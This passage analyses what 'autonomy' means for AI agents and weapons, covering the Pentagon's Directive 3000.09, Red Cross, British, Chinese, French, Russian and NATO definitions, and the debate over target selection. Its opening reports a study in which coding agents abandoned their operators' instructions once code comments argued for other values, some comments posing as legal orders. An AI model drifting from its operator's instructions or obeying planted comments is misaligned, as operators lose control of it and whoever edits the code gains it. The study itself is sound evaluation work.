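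Coding agents are a harder case. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction put speed before security by telling the agent not to recheck users' credentials before sensitive operations. Comments in the code then argued for security. The researchers also reversed each conflict, in this case with an instruction that favoured security and comments that favoured speed, and ran each version ten times with each of three models.

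GPT-5 mini followed the instruction to favour speed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. It rarely broke the reverse instruction. It also abandoned an instruction to leave personal data identifiable once comments argued for privacy, though it had obeyed the instruction when there were no such comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern in some of the conflicts. If these agents were simply forgetting their instructions, they should have forgotten them about equally in both directions. Saebo and colleagues infer that the models hold some values more strongly than others. (Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, and in one test drifted away from privacy.)

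An employee who refused to weaken security after a colleague's warning might be praised for good judgment. The agents behaved somewhat similarly, since they abandoned an assigned goal in favour of values they already seemed to have. On that reading, their deeper values did not change.

There are two reasons not to call this self-government yet. First, some of the comments looked like orders, including a notice of a new rule, "effective immediately", that cited the legal department. An agent that obeyed it may have thought it was following a more recent or more senior instruction, and so been mistaken about whom to obey. Second, the agents were easy to steer. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone able to edit the code could override the operator's instructions by inventing a security concern. An agent that escapes its operator's control in this way may just be under someone else's control.

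Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding evidence that a comment was false. An agent that weighs reasons should then return to its instruction, while one that responds only to alarming language should not. They could also remove every sign of authority from the comments and see whether the asymmetry remained.

The distinction matters to people who test such systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence with one that pursues a misreading of its commander's intent. Testers have no agreed way to tell these apart. The example compares each agent's goals with what the commander wanted, which can establish whether the agent served its commander but not whether its goals were its own.

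### What each definition requires

The definitions disagree about whether a system has to change its goals to be autonomous:

| Definition | Does autonomy require a change of goals? |
|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser | No, a fixed drive inside the system is enough |
| Sheridan and Verplank's levels | No, only the operator's role matters |
| Luck and d'Inverno | The system must generate goals, but its motivations can stay fixed |
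| ISO/IEC 22989 | The system must be able to change its goal or its intended domain of use |
| Totschnig | The system must be able to change its final goal |
| Frankfurt | No, but the system must endorse the motives it acts on |

Totschnig's condition would exclude all seven systems as people normally build them, including the robot that invents its own tasks. The ISO/IEC standard's condition is weaker because it doesn't distinguish final goals from subgoals. A coding agent that decides to repair a second program nobody mentioned might meet it. Governments are also concerned with such changes. China's account of unacceptable autonomous weapons includes "evolution", and the wording agreed at the UN in 2026 addresses systems that alter their own mission parameters. Neither concern depends on whether the machine governs itself, since a weapon that changes its targets because of a software fault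 is at least as dangerous as one that does so for a reason.

Changing goals is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-government. The robot that picks a new final goal at random every morning changes its goals more often than any person, and no philosopher discussed here would call it self-governing. A nurse may care for patients for forty years without ever changing goals. Most philosophers would still call the nurse autonomous, as long as the nurse could have reconsidered the work and given it up.

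## Autonomous weapons: selecting and engaging targets without an operator

According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), most of the definitions that governments and lawyers commonly discuss depend on whether a weapon can select and engage (attack) targets without human intervention. They do not depend on whether it can reconsider its goals. Under these definitions, a munition that soldiers carry and launch by hand is an autonomous weapon if it then finds its own target, but a drone that flies itself is not one if its pilot picks every target.

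This definition applies SIPRI's functional approach to only two functions, selecting and engaging targets. It avoids arguments about whether a weapon is intelligent, since a very simple program can pick out a radar signal, but it depends heavily on what "select" means.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to a former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it under the same number. Both versions use three categories:

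- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but its operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The 2012 version called it "human-supervised".
- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

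Supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones. A person "on the loop" therefore doesn't make a weapon semi-autonomous, however closely they watch.

The 2023 version of the directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). This changed very little, because the directive still defines an operator as a person.

A weapon's category determines who has to approve it. An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks and fire at equipment, not people. This exemption can cover a ship's close-in defence gun, for example. The 2023 version extended it to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

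The definition also covers more weapons than the directive does, so anyone who quotes the glossary alone will overestimate how many weapons the Pentagon reviews. The definition includes landmines, as Lundgren and Wood noted, but the directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

The categories also differ in a less obvious way. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if the department *intends* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. Suppose a drone's software could select and attack tanks by itself, but its manual requires the pilot to pick each one. The drone seems to meet both definitions. Under the 2023 version, it avoids the senior review if the department doesn't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Commanders need approval to use it in a way the department doesn't intend. Its category then depends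 partly on plans and manuals, so nobody can determine it by inspecting the hardware alone.

Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle had to be designed so that, if it lost its radio link, it would not attack targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons doesn't repeat this requirement. The omission may not matter much, since a weapon designed to select and attack targets on its own when cut off would have an autonomous mode and would need the review anyway. But the old rule also covered weapons that might do this by accident.

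### Why a fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous

A fire-and-forget missile finds its way to the target after launch with no further help. The directive nevertheless lists such missiles as semi-autonomous. An imaginary attack on a warship shows why:

1. A pilot detects an enemy warship 60 kilometres away and decides to attack it.
2. The pilot launches a missile towards the place where the ship should be. At 300 metres a second, the flight takes 200 seconds.
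3. Near that place, the missile's seeker switches on and scans a patch of sea, known as the "acquisition basket".
4. The missile detects a ship in the basket and homes in on it.

The pilot selects the ship before launch, and nobody intervenes afterwards. The directive counts the missile as semi-autonomous because its users rely on tactics and procedures to maximise the chance that only the selected target is in the basket when the seeker switches on. A warship travelling at 15 metres a second moves 3 kilometres in 200 seconds. If the basket has a radius of 5 kilometres, the ship will still be inside, and the pilot can check whether any other vessel is close enough to enter. If a ferry strays in and the missile hits it, the directive classes this as an "unintended engagement", and the missile is still considered semi-autonomous.

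An anti-radar loitering munition such as the Harpy also works without further help, but its operator starts with less information:

1. An operator believes that the enemy has air-defence radars somewhere in a region, but doesn't know where they are or when they will be on.
2. The operator launches the munition, which circles over the region.
3. A radar switches on, and its signal matches a description stored in the munition.
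4. The munition dives on the radar.

Here the operator selected a type of target, but nobody selected this particular radar. The 2023 version defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla, and excludes a general class or a particular model of tank or aircraft. "Radars of this type" is a class, so the munition is autonomous. The 2012 version did not define the term, which left more room to argue that a class qualified.

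In their last seconds, both weapons compare what they sense with a stored pattern and steer towards the match. They differ in what a person knew at launch. Loitering does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The Council on Foreign Relations explained before the 2023 revision that a non-autonomous munition can wait for a good moment to strike a target that a person has already designated.

Information available at launch also goes out of date. If the weapon aimed at the warship flew at only 50 metres a second, it would need 20 minutes to cover 60 kilometres, and the ship could move 18 kilometres in that time. The seeker would have to search a much larger area, which would probably contain other ships. The directive requires procedures that "maximize the probability" of finding only the selected target, but it sets no minimum probability. A slow missile fired into a busy strait could therefore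 count as semi-autonomous even if it had a poor chance of finding the right ship.

### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon. Its 2026 paper on autonomous weapons and the laws of war, which Sari quotes, describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention". This is close to the American wording, but the Red Cross puts more emphasis on the fact that the person who activates such a weapon does not know the specific target it will strike, or exactly when and where.

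Both definitions classify the loitering munition as autonomous, because no operator selects the radar and the user does not know which radar the munition will hit or when. Both also exclude the missile that takes 200 seconds to reach a known warship, because the pilot knows the target and has a good idea of when and where the missile will hit.

The directive and the Red Cross definition seem to give different answers when a person selects a group of targets. Suppose an officer watches ten enemy tanks driving in a column and launches a munition that picks one of them. The directive's examples of a specific target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks, so the munition is semi-autonomous under the directive. It looks autonomous under the Red Cross definition, because it picks the tank without human intervention and the officer doesn't know which one it will hit.

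The American answer is reasonable if all ten tanks are lawful targets, since it then hardly matters which one the munition hits. It is less reasonable if one tank's crew has climbed out to surrender or a civilian lorry has joined the column, because the officer approved an attack on the column as it was a few minutes earlier.

The definitions also serve different purposes. The American definition helps officials decide which weapons to review, while the Red Cross is concerned with whether users can obey the laws of war. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. According to Sari, the Red Cross holds that the operator must complete this check before launching an autonomous weapon, and that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

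Sari argues that nobody can complete the check before launch, because the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack. Before launch, the operator can establish that only the enemy's army uses a certain type of radar, but not that a signal the munition picks up two hours later comes from such a radar. Sari divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, applying the law to it, and singling out the individual target. The last step is possible only after the weapon detects a potential target.

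If this is right, the Red Cross position is hard to reconcile with weapons that search for targets beyond radio contact. Either an operator has to stay in contact to finish the check, or the machine does part of it. The Red Cross could accept this and conclude that people should not use such weapons anywhere the check might fail. That would restrict a munition much more over a city than over the open sea.

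### What it means to "select"

Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on target selection, but Sari finds no authoritative account of it. "Selection" has at least three possible meanings, and whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on which one is used.

In everyday use, to select is to choose between alternatives. This fits a defence gun that faces six incoming missiles and has to shoot at one first. It fits the loitering munition badly if only one radar is switched on, because there is nothing to choose between. By this definition, the same munition would become autonomous if the enemy switched on a second radar. One could reply that the munition also "chose" the radar over every signal it ignored, but then the test is how it recognizes targets.

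Selecting could instead mean matching an object to a target profile, such as a radar signal or the shape of a ship. This better describes how the weapons work. Sari reports a widespread assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets, and only look for things that fit a profile their operators have set. But the fire-and-forget missile also matches a profile when it distinguishes the warship from the sea around it. Under this definition, the missile selects its target too, so selection no longer distinguishes it from the loitering munition.

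The remaining possibility is that selecting means deciding that something is to be attacked. The 2012 directive defined target selection this way, as a "determination" that a target or group is to be engaged. According to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive. His 2015 paper with Horowitz uses a similar test, under which a weapon is autonomous if it is meant to engage targets when no person has decided to engage those specific targets. This test depends on the person's decision, so applying it doesn't require working out whether the machine "decides" anything.

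The three meanings give these answers to the question of whether the weapon selects its target:

| Meaning of "select" | Missile sent at a known ship | Munition that finds a single radar | Gun in automatic mode facing six missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among detected objects | No, if the ship is alone | Arguably not | Yes |
| Matching a target profile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settling which specific target to attack | No, the pilot did | Yes | Yes |

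Only the bottom row uses the directive's own categories. Even there, the classification depends mostly on the word "specific", because the person who launched the loitering munition did decide to attack any radar of a certain type that appeared.

The 2023 directive ties target selection to a decision less clearly than the older wording did. It defines target selection as the "identification" of a target or group for engagement, which could refer to recognition alone. It also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to use autonomy for "identifying potential targets", so software in such a weapon may identify a potential target but may not identify a target for engagement. The distinction is presumably that software can label an object as a tank, but a person must then pick it for attack.

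Sari's own answer begins with how armed forces choose targets. In NATO's targeting process, staff take a pool of candidates and repeatedly apply military, legal and other criteria until they approve some for attack. For example, staff might start with 300 sites, keep the 40 that belong to the enemy's air defences, and decide to attack the 12 mobile radars among them. People have then done most of the narrowing before a loitering munition completes it by finding one of the 12.

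On a broad reading, selection includes all of this, and no existing weapon selects targets alone. On a narrow reading, it covers only the last step, so the munition selects its target entirely by itself, but only because the definition leaves out what people contributed. Diplomats at the UN talks have switched between these readings. Sari suggests that they focus less on how to join the words "identify", "select" and "engage" and more on how the operator and the weapon divide the work.

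A lawyer would learn much more from a description of this division than from the label "autonomous". The description is less useful to an official who has to decide whether a weapon needs a senior review, because the official needs a yes or a no. It could still help if the rule named one step, for example by requiring a review whenever no person has seen the individual target.

### Software that recommends and people who approve

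All these definitions leave out software that only recommends targets. Suppose a program analyses drone video and recommends 600 targets during a ten-hour shift, and an officer approves or rejects each one. The officer has a minute for each decision. If a faster program recommends 3,600, the officer has ten seconds. In both cases a person selects every target that is struck, so the weapons are not autonomous.

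The directive explicitly permits this arrangement. A semi-autonomous weapon may use autonomy to find, track and identify potential targets, alert an operator to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control of the decision to select. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision. If one recommendation in twenty is wrong, the faster program will show the officer 180 wrong targets in a shift, and each one the officer approves will count as a human choice.

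Sari separates such software from weapons for two reasons. The software informs a decision to use force but does not apply force, so the legal rules on weapons do not cover it in the same way. It also runs on headquarters computers, which can process far more data than a munition can carry. Sari expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will do only some of the later steps of target selection, such as comparing an object with a profile.

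The separation is sound in law. Sari also observes that much of the automation in targeting comes from decision-support software. Oddly, the definition of an autonomous weapon covers a machine that does the last step on its own but not software that does most of the earlier steps, as long as a person clicks "approve" before the last one.

A two-second approval could still break the directive's other rules. The design of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, and the operator's display must support informed decisions. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the human judgment standard has no agreed definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon's surroundings. The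 directive's 2023 version also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so the standard may not apply to a targeting program at headquarters, depending on whether the department regards it as part of a weapon.

### The 2026 debate over the Pentagon's terms

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the latest public ones.

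The memorandum does not define an autonomous weapon, but it requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A munition that uses AI to search for targets beyond radio range would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, unless preparations before launch count as control.

Officials' accounts of what the directive requires don't always match its text. In June, a Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". But *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS before the 2023 revision, had explained that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. That phrase isn't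 in the 2023 version either. The former official writing in War on the Rocks recalls that many people inside the Pentagon thought the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling them.

Tan would keep the directive's categories but clarify their limits. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that an aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for them one by one. A tank that drives at 30 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes can be 10 kilometres away in any direction, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. They would also have to tell these tanks from others of the same model. At that point the "specific target group" is almost the same as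 a class of targets in an area, which the directive treats as grounds for calling a weapon autonomous.

The directive could address this by setting an expiry time for a selection, or by requiring a drone to check with its operator if the group breaks up. It already requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area to stop or request more input. But this rule does not solve the problem if the commander intended a wide area.

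CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, which is to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. The paper argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, although command software can combine sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike.

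This would close a gap. If one program picks the targets and sends orders to a hundred simple drones, none of the drones selects a target, and a reviewer who examined only the drones could miss the autonomous part. The existing wording might already cover the program if the department treated it and the drones as a single weapon system, but the proposal would remove the doubt. It would not cover the program that recommends 3,600 targets to an officer, because the officer's approval is a further intervention. CSIS also expects its definition to bring in any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", but that phrase is much broader than the definition itself and would include software that schedules fuel deliveries.

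Members of Congress have focused on safeguards. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations (Gallego, 2026). The last of these covers software that the definitions omit. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require that human operators be able to supervise the systems, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Whether a loitering munition could meet that requirement depends on whether supervision means watching the attack or only planning it.

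Outsiders cannot easily find out how the Pentagon applies its definitions. Tan reads the directive as showing that the United States does not currently authorize any offensive "fully autonomous" weapons, and knows of no reports to the contrary. But the directive includes a process for approving such weapons, and its text cannot show whether anyone has used that process. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have come under the policy.

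The word "fully" creates a further problem because the directive has no "fully autonomous" category. This matters in the dispute between the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic, which refused to drop a contractual ban on the model's use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* treats the dispute mainly as one about who has the authority to set the limit, but the limit also depends on how the weapons are defined. If a ban covers only "fully autonomous" weapons, and "fully" means that nobody can intervene, a model could run a gun that an operator supervises. If the ban follows the directive, the model may not run that gun, but it may still recommend targets to an officer who approves them.

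## Why states define autonomous weapons differently

The American directive and the Red Cross definition both count a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without an operator. Some governments have added conditions: the weapon must understand what its commander wants, learn on its own, or be impossible to stop. Each condition narrows the category, so a government that adds enough of them can promise never to build an autonomous weapon without giving up any of its existing weapons.

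### Britain: understanding the commander

The UK Ministry of Defence's drone manual, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017), defines an automated system as one that responds predictably to its sensors by following predefined rules. An autonomous system must understand "higher-level intent and direction" and use that understanding to choose between courses of action. It doesn't depend on human oversight, though a person may still monitor it.

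*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) reports that Britain told the UN talks in 2016 that an autonomous system would have to understand why its commander wanted something. Suppose an officer tells a drone to keep a bridge closed until dark. An automated drone might attack every vehicle on the bridge that matches a stored profile. A drone that was autonomous in the British sense would work out that the officer wants to delay enemy reinforcements. It might let an ambulance cross, and it might leave the bridge if the enemy started using a ford upstream.

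The manual linked these definitions to British policy and to Britain's reading of international law. It warned staff that manufacturers often call a product autonomous when British forces would call it automated. It said fully autonomous weapons were unlikely to exist for many years, "if at all", which made it easy for Britain to promise not to develop them. The campaign group Article 36 complained in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that such a "narrow and futuristic" definition undermined the promise.

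A House of Lords committee also objected, saying in 2018 that Britain was "out of step" with its partners, whose definitions looked at human intervention rather than at what the machine understood. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, later told another Lords committee that Britain's definition set a very high, possibly unattainable, bar and differed from many other states' definitions.

The definition identifies a real difference, since a machine that interprets orders can misinterpret them in ways a homing missile can't. It is also less futuristic than it was, because language models can now restate an order, infer its purpose and plan around an obstacle. Whether a weapon built on one would meet the definition depends on what "understanding" means, and the manual included no test for it.

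The ministry has since withdrawn the manual. In a 2018 concept note, the ministry conceded that there is no clear boundary between automation and autonomy. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) credited this change largely to pressure from campaigners and Parliament. In 2022 the government set a new limit, ruling out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

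In December 2023 the second Lords committee asked the government to adopt a definition close to the American one. The government refused. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) says that people in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it calls a threat to British defence interests. It also objects that a definition based on what a weapon could do would cover weapons that British forces never allow to act autonomously. The American directive only partly meets this fair objection, through its reference to how the department intends to use a weapon.

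Britain still says it has no fully autonomous weapons, but it has changed what it means by the phrase. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* uses it for weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The accountability condition rules out no weapons, because Britain also holds that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, however autonomous it is. The requirement for human involvement could rule out many, depending on what British officials consider appropriate. The 2024 response suggests that a high-speed air-defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city.

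The ministry uses "autonomous" much more broadly for other purposes. In February 2026 it described autonomous systems as platforms that sense, decide and act with "some degree of independent decision making", according to techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026). *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. Britain can buy these systems and arm some of them without breaking its promise, because the two definitions differ.

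### China: five features

China gave the UN talks a list of five basic characteristics in 2018:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
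- Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the five features but uses them to define "unacceptable" systems. China suggests that states could ban weapons that have all five, as they banned blinding lasers. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous, but they always remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate them.

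A weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features, so a manufacturer could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch or freezing the weapon's software before delivery. There is a strong case that an anti-personnel mine has the first four features, but it does not learn, so the ban would not cover it. The ban would also add little to existing law, which already prohibits indiscriminate attacks.

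Some weapons belong to neither group. A munition that searches for radars after it has flown out of radio range isn't acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. It also falls outside the unacceptable group, because it attacks only what matches its target profile and doesn't evolve. Such weapons are among those that diplomats most need to agree about. The paper invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. A criterion for evolution would help, since "human expectations" could mean those of the programmer, the commander or the public.

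China's armed forces have used a much broader definition than its diplomats. In 2011 the People's Liberation Army described a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This description doesn't mention evolution or off switches, so a ban based on it would cover far more weapons than one based on the diplomats' list.

In April 2018 China said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. On the same day its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, as CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) points out. The two announcements were consistent because the proposed ban still let countries develop and produce these weapons.

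### France, Russia and NATO

France's 2016 definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, describes weapons with no human supervision, meaning "absolutely no link" of communication or control with the chain of command. Such a weapon would move, adapt to its surroundings, choose a target and fire without human approval. France thought the weapon would probably have to learn by itself, because nobody could program every battlefield situation in advance, and might then select targets by criteria its programmers hadn't set. France said no such weapons existed. Read literally, its definition would exclude a weapon that chose all its own targets but reported its position to headquarters once an hour.

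Russia (2018) submitted its defence ministry's working definition of an "autonomous weapons system": any unmanned equipment, other than a munition, that carries out military or support tasks, whether by remote control, by itself, or through a combination of the two. This would include a remote-controlled tank even if a soldier steered it and fired its gun, but would apparently exclude a loitering munition that finds its own target.

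Russia wanted a narrower definition for the UN talks. It argued that lethal autonomous weapons were future systems with advanced AI, and that states shouldn't apply the term to existing weapons, however automated. It questioned defining them by target identification and the command to fire, because that "would have to include" weapons already in service. Russia maintained that these existing weapons select targets well and comply with the laws of war, and it opposed any discussion of drones as lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in what was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians without human involvement, according to Cole and Wilkinson.

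NATO's glossary defines autonomous systems in general, not only weapons. Under its definition, an autonomous system decides and acts to achieve "desired goals" within defined parameters, taking an "optimal but potentially unpredictable" course of action based on its knowledge of the situation. Taddeo and Blanchard criticize this as too generic, because it doesn't specify whether the goals are those of the machine, the unit or the alliance. Requiring the action to be "optimal" is also odd, because a weapon that chose its targets badly would not count as autonomous.

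Britain adopted NATO's definition without giving up its own, and Taddeo and Blanchard note that the two conflict. Under NATO's definition, an autonomous system acts within defined parameters, but Britain had told the UN that an autonomous weapon would not merely follow "a pattern of rules within defined parameters". The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm* (2023) tells British staff to consult the Concise Oxford English Dictionary first, then NATO's terms, and only then Britain's own.

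### Looking for a neutral definition

Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve definitions from between 2012 and 2020, ten from states and the other two from NATO and the Red Cross. They took wording that governments had endorsed or that appeared in official documents. Not all of this wording amounts to a definition. Norway said that it hadn't settled on one, and Israel warned against speaking of weapons as "deciding" anything.

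From the comparison, Taddeo and Blanchard drew four aspects they consider essential: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and purpose of use. Only France and China mentioned learning, but Taddeo and Blanchard include it because it makes a weapon harder to predict and raises doubts about legal reviews of a program that may later change. Five of the twelve entries gave no explicit purpose, and none specified which steps of an attack the machine would carry out.

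They also separate autonomy from control, which France and China had merged. A weapon can operate without anyone's help while a commander limits where it goes and can call it back. Governments therefore cannot delay regulation by arguing that no weapon is yet free of human control.

Their own definition borrows from Castelfranchi and Falcone and from Floridi and Sanders. In condensed form, an autonomous weapon system is an artificial agent that:

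- can change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention;
- may also be able to change its own transition rules, which determine how its states change;
- is there to exert physical force on an object or a person, and can "identify, select or attack" the target without another agent's intervention.

A munition that switches from searching to diving when it detects a radar has changed its internal state. If it also used earlier misses to adjust how strong a signal it needed before diving, it would have changed a transition rule. The definition requires only a change of state, so it includes weapons that never learn.

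Taddeo and Blanchard loosen a definition they borrow from Floridi and Sanders, who call a system autonomous if it can change its state without any stimulus, which an ordinary thermostat cannot do. Taddeo and Blanchard require only that no other *agent* intervene, so a thermostat that responds to cold air qualifies, as does nearly any homing weapon. They exclude landmines on the separate ground that a mine merely reacts to a trigger and has no goal. But a homing missile also reacts to what it senses, so the exclusion depends on deciding which machines have goals, which is no easier than deciding which are autonomous.

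The word "or" makes the definition even broader. Read literally, the definition covers fire-and-forget missiles, which the American directive calls semi-autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard call their definition value-neutral, and its wording does not say which weapons are acceptable, but a government with thousands of these missiles would have more to lose from a rule based on it than a government with none.

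### Koniar's objection

In *O definícii autonómnych zbraňových systémov*, an article in a Slovak philosophy journal, Koniar (2024) doubts that any current definition could support regulation. Koniar sorts the definitions by whether they concern the relation between human and machine or the complexity of the machine's decisions. The American and Red Cross definitions take the first approach, and Britain's took the second.

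Koniar argues that definitions based on the human-machine relation cover too much. They put the Phalanx ship-defence gun, the Patriot missile system and the Harpy in the same category as any future weapon with near-human intelligence. Armed forces are unlikely to give up effective weapons that they have used for years with little controversy. A ban based on such a definition might also cover precision munitions that reduce civilian deaths.

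Definitions based on complexity leave out most existing weapons, but nobody can say how complex a weapon must be to count as autonomous. Koniar cites the law scholar Rebecca Crootof, who compares setting this threshold to drawing a line in the sand, and Scharre, who observes that people call a new machine autonomous until they understand how it works, and then call it automated. There is also no way to test whether a weapon really understands its commander. Combining the approaches doesn't help, because the combined definition still needs a threshold for complexity.

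The objection to complexity is strong when a definition requires understanding, but weaker when it requires learning, which is much easier to check. The objection to breadth applies only if a regulation treats everything it covers alike. The Pentagon's directive does not, because it combines a broad definition with exclusions and exemptions. A treaty could likewise ban some autonomous weapons and limit how long or over what area others may operate. This is compatible with Koniar's conclusion that the debate should focus less on defining the weapons and more on characterizing them further.

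### Definitions as bargaining positions

Scholars of international relations explain the disagreement more simply, saying that governments choose definitions that protect the weapons they have or plan to buy. A demanding definition leaves existing arsenals outside any future rule, while a broad one brings them in. In a 2017 report that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, the UN's disarmament research institute predicted that supporters and opponents of these weapons would each seek a definition that served their aims. Koniar cites the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who make a similar point that a government suggests people control a weapon more closely when it calls the weapon "automatic".

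In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Bode and Huelss also argue that international norms form as armed forces develop, test and use weapons, as well as through negotiation, and that air-defence systems have already changed what counts as enough human control. Suppose several navies give their gun operators ten seconds to veto a shot, and nobody objects for thirty years. When diplomats finally discuss how much time an operator needs, ten seconds will seem normal, though no government ever proposed it as a standard.

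Some of the states' own papers fit this account. Russia cites "the practice of actual use" of automated weapons as a reason to keep them. Norway's entry in Taddeo and Blanchard's collection sets aside "highly automatic" weapons already in use, because they operate within tight limits of space and time. But a government that only wanted to keep its weapons would also cite their record, so these papers don't show whether a new norm has formed. Better evidence of a norm would be a government that had no such weapons but accepted less human control because other governments did.

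A related view is that agency is spread across people and machines. When a ship's console fires at a missile, an engineer has set the threshold for a threat, a captain has chosen the sector, the software has labelled an object, and an operator has let the veto period pass. There is then no single answer to whether the person or the machine selected the target, which explains why diplomats find "select" so hard to define. This view is less useful to a court, though courts can hold a captain responsible for a decision that several people and machines shaped.

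Scholars in the same discipline also describe states and organisations as autonomous. A state may be autonomous from its allies or from interest groups at home, and an international organisation from the governments that fund it. *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* (Tinline, 2026) argues that Britain can develop military AI without sacrificing autonomy or its alliance with the United States. This sense is close to the original Greek one. Like the engineers' sense, it requires specifying whom something is autonomous from and in what respect. For example, a British drone could be autonomous from its operator while Britain depended on an American company to keep the drone's software running.

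### Does self-interest explain the definitions?

The best evidence that self-interest shapes states' definitions comes from Britain, whose government openly refused to adopt one to avoid helping a ban. The difference between the wording used by China's army and by its diplomats also fits this account. So does the 2017 Dutch definition, which covers only attacks that nobody can stop after launch and therefore seems to exclude supervised guns such as the Dutch Goalkeeper.

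The United States fits less well. It has a large arsenal and one of the broadest definitions, so it should have wanted a narrower one. Definitions from around 2018 are set out here with each government's position on new international law that April, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) recorded it:

| State | What made a weapon autonomous | New law on fully autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
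| United States | Selecting and engaging targets without further intervention | Rejected |
| Britain | Understanding higher-level intent | Rejected |
| France | No link to the chain of command, and probably learning | Rejected |
| Russia | Advanced AI that did not yet exist | Rejected |
| China | All five features | Supported a ban on use only |

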